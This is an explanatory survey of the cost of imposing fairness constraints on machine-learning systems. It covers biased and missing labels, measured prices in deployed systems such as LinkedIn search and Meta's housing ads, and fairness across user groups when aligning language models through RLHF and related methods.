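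### Labels that record past discrimination

The methods described so far treat the recorded labels as correct. If a biased manager scored the résumés in the training data, a model that departs from those scores looks inaccurate even where it is right. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) objected that researchers accept that labels may be biased when they design fair models but forget it when they evaluate them. Once Wick and his colleagues accounted for biased labels in the evaluation, the conflict between fairness and accuracy disappeared under assumptions they considered reasonable.

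*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) analyses when a fairness rule corrects bias in the data. In its model, group A's labels are right, but some positives in group B are missing from the data or wrongly labelled negative. In an example with 800 people in A and 200 in B, the best possible classifier accepts half of each group and classifies 80% of each group correctly. Of the 100 people it accepts in B, 80 are truly positive. But half of B's positives are labelled negative in the data, so only 40 of those 100 appear positive, and ordinary training produces a classifier that rejects everyone in B.

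Equal opportunity rules that out, because the model would then have to refuse everyone in A too. The most accurate model that satisfies the rule on the biased records is the best possible classifier.

| Model | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 79% | 74% |
| Equal opportunity | 77% | 80% |
| Measured price | 2.5% | −8.1% |

The measured price is negative only because of the baseline. Relative to the best possible classifier, it is zero.

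Blum and Stangl's theorem relies on strong assumptions. The best classifier must accept the same share of both groups and err at random, at the same rate in each, so the groups' true base rates are equal. The bias must also be unrelated to people's features, B must be small enough, and the labels must be predictable enough. If B is at most a third of the population and the best classifier errs for fewer than a quarter of people, equal opportunity recovers that classifier however strong the bias is.

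The rule can do harm outside these limits. Suppose the groups are of equal size, the best classifier accepts half of each and errs for 30% of people, and 80% of B's positives are recorded as negative. An ordinarily trained model then refuses everyone in B, so it is right about 70% of A and 50% of B, or 60% overall. Under equal opportunity, the model that is most accurate on the records refuses everyone in both groups, and true accuracy falls to 50%.

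Other rules recover the best classifier less often. Equalised odds works if positives are missing but not if they are mislabelled, because B's mislabelled positives look like false positives and no classifier can match A's rates. Demographic parity fails if positives are missing, because the best classifier accepts a smaller share of the people left in B's data. Blum and Stangl also consider it inadequate for mislabelling. However, it would work in the example above, where mislabelling removes nobody and the best classifier accepts half of each group.

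*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended the result to any data distribution and any family of models, provided that the family's most accurate classifier is robust and already fair. This condition is the main limitation of the whole argument, because if the most accurate classifier on the true labels is unfair, making it fair lowers accuracy on those labels.

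The experimental evidence is thin. A reviewer of Wick and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS (2019) objected that all its data were synthetic and that its method assumed a supply of fair unlabelled data. *How to be fair?* (2024) adds that Wick and colleagues themselves reported that every other fairness method failed when the bias lay in who was included in the data. *ABCFair* did test real data, but only one dataset, on school performance, with both a biased and an unbiased label for each person. Fairer models were less accurate on the biased labels and more accurate on the unbiased ones, and the methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones.

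Anyone who says that the price is an artefact of biased labels therefore has to show that the labels are biased. The records alone aren't enough, because in the example they would look the same if only 40 of the 100 disputed people in B were truly positive, and the real price would then be 2.5%. A large difference in recorded base rates is a warning sign when other evidence suggests similar true rates, as Blum and Stangl note for arrests for some crimes. The best check is to find the true labels of a random sample of the people whose decisions the fairness rule changes, since only they affect the price. If the rule turns refusals into acceptances and more than half of these people are truly positive, it raises accuracy.

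### Outcomes missing for people who were refused

A lender learns whether people repay only by lending to them. In the example with 1,000 applicants in each group, the most profitable rule earned 560 units, and demographic parity added 300 people in group B with an estimated 40% chance of repaying. If the lender has always refused such people, it has no outcomes for them. The two rules make identical decisions for past borrowers, so the price measured on those borrowers alone is zero. If the analyst counts everyone without an outcome as a defaulter, the price is 54%. If all 300 would have repaid, demographic parity would raise profit by 54%. Such a wide range is a sign that the data can't determine the price.

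Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* what an analyst can conclude when some outcomes are missing. They measure accuracy by correct yes-or-no decisions and fairness by demographic parity, so the missing outcomes affect only accuracy. To test a current model, they assume it was right in every case with a missing outcome. This assumption is the least favorable to any alternative, so an alternative that outperforms the current model under it would do so whatever the missing outcomes are.

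For example, suppose the current model approves a certain type of applicant. Loan officers, who make the final decision, lent to 60 of 100 such people, and 55 of those 60 defaulted. Even if the other 40 would all have repaid, refusing this type would be right 55 times and approving it 45 times. If 35 of the 60 had defaulted, either decision could be better, depending on how many of the other 40 would have repaid.

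When the current model fails this test, Liu and colleagues can build a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and at least as fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. They also calculate the largest improvement that anyone can guarantee to both groups. But the method requires some observed outcomes of both kinds for every type of applicant, so a lender that always refuses one type can't use it.

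A stronger assumption, that acceptance is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded features, gives an exact answer. Observed outcomes can then represent the missing ones, so an accepted applicant who had a 25% chance of acceptance counts four times. Liu and colleagues use such weights to estimate the frontier and test for a less discriminatory alternative. The assumption fails if loan officers relied on something the data don't contain, such as an interview. The weighted estimate won't reveal this failure, because its interval can be narrow and still exclude the true price. Liu and colleagues' October 2026 draft does not yet apply the method to real data.

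A lender can make the assumption true by approving some applicants at random. Lending to 100 of the 800 people in group B with the lower score would cost about 20 units of profit. If 40 of them repaid, the interval for the price of demographic parity would run from about 0% to 21%. Lending to 400 would cost about 80 units and narrow the interval to between 6% and 16%.

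## Prices measured on real data and deployed systems

A study that reports no price of fairness may have found a price of exactly zero, found one too small to distinguish from chance, or not measured it at all. Published studies include all three cases, while others report losses of more than a quarter of a model's accuracy.

### A fixed number of places

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found almost no loss in four tasks where a programme had limited resources:

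- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health care to the 500 people most likely to return to jail. The researchers compared racial groups.
- San Jose, California, can't inspect all 4,500 of its apartment buildings and similar properties every year. Here they compared richer and poorer neighbourhoods.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to support students at risk of dropping out. The model selected 10,000 of about 300,000, and the comparison was between students who were old for their grade and the rest.
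- DonorsChoose, a website where teachers raise money for their classrooms, supplied public data for a test case. The model selected 1,000 requests that were likely to go unfunded, and the researchers compared schools by poverty.

The fairness rule, equal opportunity, required people who needed help to have the same chance of selection in each group. Without the rule, this chance was about 50% higher for white people in Johnson County than for others. Rodolfa and his colleagues trained many ordinary models, chose a good one and set a separate threshold for each group, keeping the total number selected the same. They then applied the model and its thresholds to people from a later period.

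Precision, the share of selected people who needed help, changed by no more than one percentage point in any task. None of the changes was statistically significant, with p-values between 0.47 and 0.84. When a programme has a fixed number of places, precision is proportional to the number of people in need it reaches, so the percentage loss of precision is a price of fairness. In Johnson County, 12% of the people in the data returned to jail within a year, and the model's precision was about 58%, or 4.8 times that rate. A loss of one point there would mean reaching five fewer people in need, a price of about 2%. The price was therefore probably small, though the study does not show that it was zero.

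The fixed number of places helps to explain this result, because equal opportunity can only move places from one group to another. Each move loses the difference between two scores near the cut-off. Suppose 40 of the 500 places move, and the difference grows steadily from zero to ten percentage points as the thresholds move apart. The programme then reaches two fewer people in need, out of about 290. By contrast, the lender with 1,000 applicants in each group had no fixed number of loans, and equal opportunity made it approve 675 more people at an expected loss.

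Rodolfa and colleagues add that people in need are common on both sides of a high cut-off, so reassigning a few places between groups closes much of the gap. They expect a larger loss of precision if a programme has enough places to reach people with low scores, or if the model is much less accurate for one group. In Johnson County, however, precision was nearly the same with and without the fairness rule for every number of places they tried.

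The researchers also picked the best model for each group separately, but this more complicated method brought no benefit. It worked badly for Hispanic people, who made up only 11% of the data. With so few people, the chosen model tended to look more precise than it was, so the method gave the group too few places. When the researchers resampled the data to raise the Hispanic share above 20%, the method became competitive with using a single model.

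### Adjusting thresholds or changing the training

Changing thresholds after training leaves a model's scores unchanged. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) instead penalised unfairness during training and found that the models predicted worse for almost every group.

The researchers used three American medical databases, with about 26,000, 199,000 and 8 million patients. The models predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. The researchers compared patients by sex, race or age, with up to six groups at a time. They tested 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute, each with six kinds of penalty at ten strengths. With few exceptions, a stronger penalty for violating equal opportunity or equalised odds steadily reduced performance in all groups.

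Demographic parity had more varied effects. Sometimes it hardly changed performance, and in one case, predicting readmission at Stanford's hospitals, it raised the AUC (a measure of how well the scores rank patients) from 0.66 to 0.69 for Black patients. The penalties also didn't always make the model fairer. In another test, the strongest penalty for unequal opportunity between the sexes slightly widened the gap it was supposed to close.

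These results don't give a price of fairness, because a fall in AUC is not a loss of utility. The rule was also much stricter than most hospitals would need. It required the same distribution of scores in every group, which would make the groups' rates equal at every threshold, but a hospital that treats everyone above one threshold needs equal rates only at that threshold. Pfohl and colleagues note that their use of penalties may have led to larger losses than imposing fairness as a constraint would have.

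Cruz and Hardt compared the two approaches. On each of five census datasets with four racial groups, they trained 1,000 models, some with fairness methods that alter the data or the training. They then took the most accurate model, regardless of its fairness, and adjusted its thresholds to satisfy equalised odds at different levels of strictness. At every level, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error. The result was the same on a smaller medical survey with three groups. Theorists have constructed cases where adjusting thresholds isn't the best method, but Cruz and Hardt found none in their data. They tested only tabular data, not images or text.

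Earlier comparisons often favoured the more complicated methods because they compared thresholds that satisfied the rule exactly with methods that satisfied it only roughly, or because they started from models of different quality. So when a deployer is allowed to set a threshold for each group, a loss measured by training with a fairness penalty can overstate the price of fairness.

In the same study, the price was exactly zero for two of the census tasks, predicting who had a job and who had moved house, when Cruz and Hardt included only Black and white people. The most accurate model's rates already differed by less than one percentage point between the two groups, so a rule that allows a one-point gap would not change any decisions. Cruz and Hardt concluded that these two tasks, with only two groups, are poor tests of a fairness method.

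### More groups and stricter rules

Including more groups usually widens the largest gap between any two of them. In predicting income from census data, the most accurate model's largest gap in equalised odds was 16 percentage points with two racial groups and 38 points with four.

A wide gap in acceptance rates doesn't always mean a large loss of accuracy, however. In Jiang and Dobriban's tests on similar income data with five groups, enforcing demographic parity alone lowered accuracy by only one point, although the original gap was 25 points. Enforcing only equalised odds lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

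The choice of method also made a large difference to accuracy. When Jiang and Dobriban imposed four fairness criteria at once on the COMPAS data, their method lost 10% of the accuracy and an earlier algorithm by Celis and colleagues lost 26%, so at least the extra loss from the earlier algorithm was due to the method and is not part of the price of fairness.

*MIFair* (2026) tested a method on intersecting groups, which are defined by more than one attribute. The method penalises a model when its decisions carry information about people's groups. At its strongest setting, the penalty reduced the gap in decision rates between groups by 96% and reduced accuracy by at most 9.1%. A weaker penalty removed much of the gap with a smaller loss of accuracy.

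In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) predicted strokes among 11,160 American patients with an irregular heartbeat. They divided the patients into Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and tried 12 fairness methods, alone and in combination, on seven types of model. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points with one method and 2.6 points with a combination. The gap in equalised odds widened on average, and narrowed in only 22% of the runs with one method and 26% of those with a combination. Because most of the models did not become fairer, these average losses do not measure the price of fairness.

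One likely reason for the failures is that the test patients came from different states and later years than the training patients. Black patients made up 9% of the training data and 28% of the test data, and the share of patients who had a stroke was twice as high in the test data.

The best results were much better than the average. With a fairness method, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached an accuracy of 0.908 with a gap of only 1.4 points. The most accurate model without a fairness method reached 0.913, so the price of fairness was about 0.5%. That difference is about 12 of the 2,383 test patients and may be due to chance. The price looks higher when compared with simply predicting that nobody will have a stroke. That prediction is right for 85% of the test patients, and the fair model loses 8% of the most accurate model's improvement over it.

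### A live test at LinkedIn

Live tests can measure how users respond to a fairness rule, which historical data can't show. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes such a test at LinkedIn, where recruiters search for job candidates. The company wanted the top results to have about the same proportions of women and men as all matching candidates.

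Its algorithm fills the list from the top. If one gender is about to fall below its minimum number at some position, the algorithm adds the highest-scoring remaining candidate of that gender. Otherwise it adds the highest-scoring candidate of any gender that hasn't reached its maximum. If 40% of the matching candidates are women, for example, the top ten must include four.

In 2018, LinkedIn gave this ranking to a random half of several hundred thousand recruiters for three weeks, while the other half kept the ordinary ranking. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The less well represented gender typically went from about 77% of its proportional share of the top 100 places to about 99%.

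The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and that candidates answered positively each changed by no more than 1%, with p-values above 0.5. Measured in messages, the price of fairness was too small to detect in this test. LinkedIn then introduced the new ranking for all its recruiters. Geyik and colleagues didn't report whether the change affected hiring. The number of messages sent may also be an insensitive measure, because a recruiter who plans to contact 20 people may do so whichever list they see.

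### Meta's housing ads

Meta's change to its housing ads had a clearer cost. The company made the change under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over alleged discrimination. Its Variance Reduction System tracks the share of an ad's views that goes to each gender and estimated racial group. It compares these shares with the groups' shares of all ads recently shown to people eligible to see the ad. If a group falls short, the system changes the advertiser's bids in the auctions that decide which ad a person sees.

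The settlement defines the gap as the share of an ad's appearances that would have to move between groups to match the target. Among ads shown at least 1,000 times, the gap must be 10% or less by race for 81% of them and by gender for 91.7%.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside by buying 36 pairs of identical ads and labelling one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. The ads were for hair products, golf, universities, insurance and financial products, and each ran for a day with a budget of $20. In the 18 pairs that tested race, the gap was always above 10% without the system and always below 10% with it.

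The system reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching a given number of people by 12%. These two results agree well, because a 12% higher cost means reaching 10.7% fewer people for the same money. Levelling down occurred in four of six pairs for the hair product, where the ad reached fewer people in both groups.

The two ads in a pair went to different random audiences to stop them from competing, so other advertisers' bids could explain some of the difference. The test also doesn't show whether large campaigns lose as much. But Imana and colleagues found that splitting an ad's budget reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. The 9.8% loss therefore reflects this particular system, and the price of fairness is probably lower.

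The official compliance reports can't reveal this cost. Meta pays an outside reviewer to check them, but the reviewer receives only the number of times each ad appeared to each group and the resulting gaps, not what advertisers paid. The reports also count appearances instead of people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced by gender.

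Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, apparently with a looser rule. When the researchers labelled the hair product ad as a housing ad, about 43% to 44% of its appearances were to Black users. The share was 55% to 60% when they labelled it as a job or credit ad, and 60% to 65% without the system. A low price of fairness for job and credit ads could mean only that the system changes little.

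### Comparison with the worst case

The table compares the measured losses with their upper limits. Equal-rate rules can reduce accuracy by at most 50%. For the stroke model, the limit is 6.7%, because strokes are rare.

When the number of places is fixed, random selection sets an upper limit on the price of equal opportunity, because it gives everyone in need the same chance of a place and its precision equals the base rate. Johnson County's model was 4.8 times as precise as random selection, so the price there can't exceed 1 − 1/4.8, or 79%. The models in the other three programmes were about twice as precise as random selection, so the limit for them is about 50%.

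Suppose half of the matching candidates on LinkedIn are women and the value of a list is the sum of its candidates' values. A representative list can keep the best half of any list, so it loses at most 50% of that list's value. For an ad with a fixed budget, the loss can approach 100%. If reaching a woman cost ten times as much as reaching a man, reaching equal numbers would cut the total number of people reached by 82% compared with reaching only men.

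| Data | Groups | Fairness rule | Baseline | Measured loss | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, jobs and moving house | 2 | Equalised odds, gap of 1 point allowed | Most accurate of 1,000 models | 0% | 50% |
| Four public programmes | 2 or 3 | Equal opportunity, fixed number of places | Best model without the rule | At most 1 point of precision, not detectable | About 50% to 79% |
| LinkedIn searches | 2 | Proportional representation | Existing ranking | Within 1% of messages, not detectable | 50% if genders are equally common |
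| Stroke patients | 4, intersecting | Equalised odds, gap of 1.4 points left | Best of seven models | 0.5% of accuracy, possibly chance | 6.7% |
| Census, income | 5 | Demographic parity, gap of about 6 points left | Same model without the rule | 1.3% of accuracy | 50% |
| Census, income | 5 | Four criteria, gaps of 5 points allowed | Same model without the rules | 13% of accuracy | 50% limit doesn't apply |
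| Census, income | 5 | Three criteria, gaps of 10 points allowed | Same model without the rules | 27% of accuracy | 50% limit doesn't apply |
| Test of *MIFair* | Intersecting | Demographic parity, 96% of the gap removed | Same model without the penalty | Up to 9.1% of accuracy | Depends on the number of labels |
| Meta's housing ads | 2 | Limited gap from the eligible audience | Same ads without the system | 9.8% of people reached | No general limit below 100% |
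| Clinical risk models | 2 to 6 | Equal distributions of scores | Same model without the penalty | Price not measured | Not applicable |

### Why the prices differ

The strictness of the rule has the clearest effect, because the three rows on income show it with the same groups and similar models.

The loss rises so steeply partly because base rates differ between groups, which makes it hard to satisfy several criteria together. The loss under demographic parity alone may have stayed at one point because many people had scores near the threshold.

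Most of the low prices in the table come from systems that use people's group membership when making decisions. The models for public programmes and for income had a separate threshold for each group, and LinkedIn's algorithm counted women and men. Meta's system doesn't receive an individual's race or gender when it adjusts a bid. It relies on a summary of the viewer's data and a deliberately blurred measure of the ad's current gap. The lack of individual group data may account for part of its higher price, but the systems differ in too many other ways to be sure. In the earlier example with 100 people in each group, hiding group membership while keeping everything else the same raised the price of demographic parity from 2.9% to 18%.

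The estimates also depend on the choice of utility. Hardt and colleagues' figures for credit scores, 7% to 30%, are higher than most in the table partly because they measure profit instead of accuracy.

A weak baseline can make a loss of accuracy look like a gain. In Souligne and colleagues' study, one combination of fairness methods raised the accuracy of a single decision tree from 0.867 to 0.900, an apparent improvement of 3.8%. But the new model is 1.4% less accurate than the best ordinary model, which scored 0.913, and its gap in equalised odds is still 35 percentage points.

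## One language model for users who want different things

Developers usually train a language model on a single set of preferences, pooled from many people who disagree. Pleasing some users can then mean disappointing others, even though the model's answers aren't limited in number like the loans or programme places that a classifier is used to allocate.

### The two-answer example

Suppose two thirds of users want answer A to some question and one third want answer B. Each answer is worth 1 to the users who want it and 0 to the rest. The model can't tell users apart, so everyone has the same chance of getting A.

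| Rule | Chance of A | Utility if you want A | Utility if you want B | Average | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0% |
| Proportional fairness among users | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/9 | 16.7% |
| Max-min fairness | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 25% |

Proportional fairness gives each answer in proportion to the share of users who prefer it. If two-thirds of users prefer one answer and one-third prefer another, the model gives the first answer with probability p = 2/3, because that value maximises p^(2/3) × (1 − p)^(1/3). Drawing a user at random and giving that user's favourite answer has the same effect. Economists call this method a random dictatorship.

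If there are only three users, both prices are exactly the fair-division limits for three players with equal maxima. For a million users, the general limits are close to 100%, but two answers can't produce such a loss. If a share s of users, at least half, want A, proportional fairness loses

3 − 2s − 1/s,

which never exceeds 17.2%. Max-min fairness loses 1 − 1/(2s), which stays below 50%. The rules differ most when the minority is tiny. If 1% of users want B, proportional fairness costs 1%, while max-min fairness still gives B half the time and costs 49.5%.

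In these figures, every user is a player. If the players were two equally weighted groups, the price of fairness would be zero under either rule, as with the hospital's models X and Y.

The price of fairness is also zero if the model can tell users apart and adapt to them, as it is for a classifier with a separate rule for each group. The average then rises from 2/3 to 1, so treating all users alike lowers the average by a third, even without a fairness rule.

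### Which conditions hold

Most conditions of the fair-division theorem hold in this example. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so they can mix answers, and no user's utility is negative. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proved that the achievable combinations of utilities form a convex set if each user's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. Developers often require the trained model to stay close to the original, which keeps the set convex but may make the users' maxima unequal.

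The assumption that someone knows the users' utilities and can compare them is more doubtful. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated utilities from the choices of 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses. Letting a randomly chosen person decide each answer would have lost 26.0% of the highest possible total utility. In similar data on other subjects, the loss ranged from 15.7% for allocating kidneys to 41.8% for trolley problems, and it was larger where majorities were narrower.

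These losses look large partly because utility is measured relative to a coin toss between the two responses. On that scale, the best average in the two-answer example is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 and the proportionally fair one is 5/9 − 1/2 = 1/18, so the price is 67% instead of 16.7%. Users who get the answer they dislike also have negative utility, so the theorem no longer applies. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the loss from a random dictatorship can then approach 100%. This happens when a few people care strongly about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way.

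### What pairwise comparisons leave out

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses and say which they prefer. Developers rarely ask people how much they value a response. They fit a reward model, which gives each response a single score, to predict people's choices. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

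In the two-answer example, A wins two thirds of the comparisons, so its score exceeds B's by ln 2. If the original model gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives them in the ratio

2^(1/λ) to 1,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, it gives A 67% of the time, which is proportionally fair. With λ = 0.1, it gives A 99.9% of the time. This explains why researchers describe RLHF so differently. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, analyse it without the penalty and find that it always gives the majority's answer, however narrow the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse a model that reproduces people's choices in proportion.

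Now suppose A is worth only 0.1 to the users who want it, while B is still worth 1 to the others. If people always choose the answer they prefer, the comparisons are the same as before.

| Policy | Average utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.33 | 0% |
| A two thirds of the time | 0.16 | 53% |
| Always A | 0.07 | 80% |

The two-to-one mixture is still proportionally fair, but its price has risen from 16.7% to 53%. So in this example, comparisons are enough to find the proportionally fair mixture but not its price. An analyst who used the majority's answer as the baseline would conclude that fairness had more than doubled total utility.

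### Distortion

Real people choose inconsistently, and this reveals something about how much they care, since people with weak preferences are more likely to pick the other response. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much welfare a developer can still lose. They put all utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that a user chooses response x over y with probability

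1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

The larger β is, the more reliably people choose the response they value more. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

For example, let β = 5. A fifth of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining users value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The first group chooses the special response 99% of the time and the second group 38% of the time, so the special response wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The other responses also tie with each other. Yet the special response has an average utility of 0.20, and each of the others only 0.08. The minority's strong preferences count for too little because a choice probability can't rise above 100%.

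Gölz and colleagues proved that if there are many responses and each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

This is 1.08 for β = 1, a loss of 8%, and 2.5 for β = 5, a loss of 61%. More users don't help, because the limit holds even with infinitely many comparisons.

One method achieves this limit. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. In particular, it wins at least half of its comparisons with the mixture that has the highest average utility. The curve of choice probabilities is steepest where two responses are equally good, with a slope of β/4, and flatter elsewhere. Its average slope between a difference of 0 and a difference of 1 is βℓ, where ℓ is smaller than 1/4. It follows that x's chance of beating y exceeds one half by at most

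β × (u(x)/4 − ℓ u(y)).

Averaging over users and responses shows that the Nash mixture's utility is at least 4ℓ times the best utility. The distortion is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the limit above.

RLHF can do worse than Nash learning. Its worst-case distortion is at least about β when β is large, twice that of Nash learning, if the language model doesn't have to stay close to the original model. If it does, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. In Gölz and colleagues' example, nearly all the training comparisons involve a response that the original model hardly ever gives. The language model has to choose between two other responses, but their scores mostly reflect how each did against the rare one, and the worse of the two gets the higher score.

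Distortion and the price of fairness both compare a model with the same best total, but they measure different losses. Distortion comes from not knowing people's utilities and arises even without a fairness rule, while the price of fairness remains even if the developer knows every utility. In the original two-answer example, always giving A has no distortion, although a third of users get nothing. If a fair model learned from comparisons falls 40% short of the best total, some of the shortfall may therefore come from missing information rather than from the fairness rule.

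### Proportional answers from comparisons

With more than two answers, pairwise comparisons don't determine how many people like each answer best, so Kim and colleagues use an upper limit. If an answer wins only 30% of its comparisons with its strongest rival, at most 30% of people can like it best. Their method gives each answer with a probability proportional to this limit. When there are only two answers, the limit equals the share of people who prefer each one.

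In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF's choice won 77.8% of comparisons with a random film, and the proportional method's choice won 59.9%. In two tests with a language model, the proportional method lowered the win rate by only about one percentage point, from 77.0% to 76.1% and from 84.8% to 84.0%. In the first of these two tests, however, it hardly made the answers more proportional. The worst-represented group got its favourite kind of answer 14% as often as its share of the population would justify, compared with 13% under ordinary training. These drops in win rate are also not prices of fairness, because win rates count how many people prefer a response but not how much they prefer it.

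### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies max-min fairness to this problem. The method sorts people into groups with similar preferences and fits a reward model for each group. It then trains the language model, at each step raising the score of whichever group is worst off.

They tested it on a model with 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4 simulating the users. The table shows how often each group preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, for three pairs of groups. In the first row, the first group in each pair had ten times as many users as the second.

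| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, ten to one | 55.1% and 45.1% | 54.0% and 46.0% | 56.0% and 45.0% |
| Pooled, equal numbers | 56.0% and 52.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 55.9% and 52.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% and 60.0% | 54.5% and 56.0% | 57.8% and 55.6% |

Compared with the first row, the minority gains 10 to 15 points and the majority loses nothing. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe the training data for MaxMin-RLHF as split equally between the two groups, so the second row is the better comparison. There the minority gains 2 to 8 points. A majority lost at most about one point compared with any of the pooled models they trained. With only 50 test prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about seven points, so the test can't rule out a moderate loss for the majority or establish the smaller gains.

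If these gains are real, the pooled model can't have been the utilitarian optimum, because both groups did better under MaxMin-RLHF than under pooled training when the groups were equal in size. The same problem affects a small controlled test in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026). Learning separate rewards for different kinds of preference raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 points to 9.6. These results show that pooling was a poor way to learn what people wanted. Measuring the price of fairness would require learning each group's preferences separately, training one model for the highest average and another for the fair outcome, and comparing their totals.

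MaxMin-RLHF can perform poorly when the worst-off group is small, because it learns that group's preferences from that group's data alone. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) instead has the reward models share a layer trained on all groups' data. When 1% of the data came from a minority that wanted film reviews to be positive and short, this raised the minority's average score from 0.590 to 0.687, compared with 0.808 for a model trained with the true scores. On mathematics problems, the shared layer also helped when the minority supplied up to 10% of the data, but it lowered the minority's score at 15% and 20%, so a group with enough data of its own may do better without sharing.

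Focusing only on the worst-off group doesn't always serve it best. *APPA* (2026) compares several ways of combining groups' rewards, using survey questions on which people in eight countries disagree. Its adaptive method gave the worst-served group a higher score than training on either the minimum reward alone or the average did. Training on the minimum must have fallen short because of how the training worked, not because of max-min fairness itself.

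### Adapting to the user

Many services know something about their users from settings or earlier conversations. In the two-answer example, even imperfect knowledge can eliminate the price of fairness. If the model guesses correctly for 90% of the users who want A and 90% of those who want B, following the guess gives everyone an expected utility of 0.9. No other policy has a higher total utility, and both fairness rules select this one, so the price is zero. It stays zero as long as the guesses are right for more than two thirds of each group.

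Users usually belong to several groups at once, such as parents and people over 60, but each user gets only one answer. Training a separate model for every combination would leave little data for each. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) devised a method that learns one policy for all the groups from a single comparison per user. For each group, they compare the average utility its members get with the average they would get from the best single mixture for that group.

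The test used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people from six overlapping groups, one of which contained everybody. All policies had to stay fairly close to serving the coffees at random. For the worst-served group, the ratio of best to actual utility averaged 1.08 (a loss of about 7%) with the new method, 1.28 (about 22%) with Nash learning and 1.12 (about 11%) with random serving. Nash learning, which served the same mixture to everyone, was better than random serving for the population as a whole but worse for several groups.

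The new method had the lowest estimated ratio in all six groups, including the group of everyone. Protecting the worst-served group therefore didn't reduce the average here. These results come from real people's ratings, unlike those for MaxMin-RLHF, but the experimenters simulated the comparisons, and choosing among four coffees is far simpler than having a conversation.

### Languages that share a vocabulary

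Users who write in different languages compete for space in a language model's vocabulary, the fixed-size set of tokens it uses to read text. Byte-pair encoding, a standard way to build the vocabulary, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly adds the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces as a new entry. The language with the most training text therefore gets most of the entries, and text in other languages breaks into more tokens. The same request then takes longer to process in those languages, and costs more if the company charges by the token. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) modifies the method to be fairer across languages.

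A hypothetical example shows how to calculate the loss in compression. Suppose English and Swahili share 100,000 entries, and 90% of pages are in English. Each additional entry saves less than the one before.

| Entries for English and Swahili | Tokens per English page | Tokens per Swahili page | Tokens for 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 and 10,000 | 300 | 500 | 320,000 |
| 70,000 and 30,000 | 320 | 400 | 328,000 |
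| 50,000 and 50,000 | 350 | 350 | 350,000 |

The even split, which makes page lengths equal, requires 9.4% more tokens in total than the first split. The middle split removes 60% of the gap between the languages with only 2.5% more tokens. But if each language counts equally, whatever its share of the pages, the even split also has the lowest average length, so there is no trade-off. A developer would still have to test whether the longer English pages make the model less accurate, because token counts don't measure accuracy.

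## Who bears the cost and how it changes over time

Two models with the same price of fairness can differ in which groups lose. One may lower accuracy for a well-served group and raise it for a badly served one, while the other makes both groups worse off. The price can also change over time, because receiving a loan or a treatment affects how the same person will score at the next decision.

### When both groups lose

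Liang and colleagues proved that a model's inputs determine whether narrowing the gap between two groups' error rates can mean raising both rates. They compared the groups' errors under two rules, one that minimizes error for group A and one that minimizes error for group B. Inputs are group-balanced if each group has a lower error than the other under its own best rule, and group-skewed if the same group has the lower error under both rules.

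With balanced inputs, the fairness–accuracy frontier runs from A's best rule to B's best rule, and every step along it lowers one group's error and raises the other's. With skewed inputs, the frontier extends further, to the rule with the smallest gap between the two groups' errors. Along this extra stretch, both errors rise, but the better-served group's rises faster.

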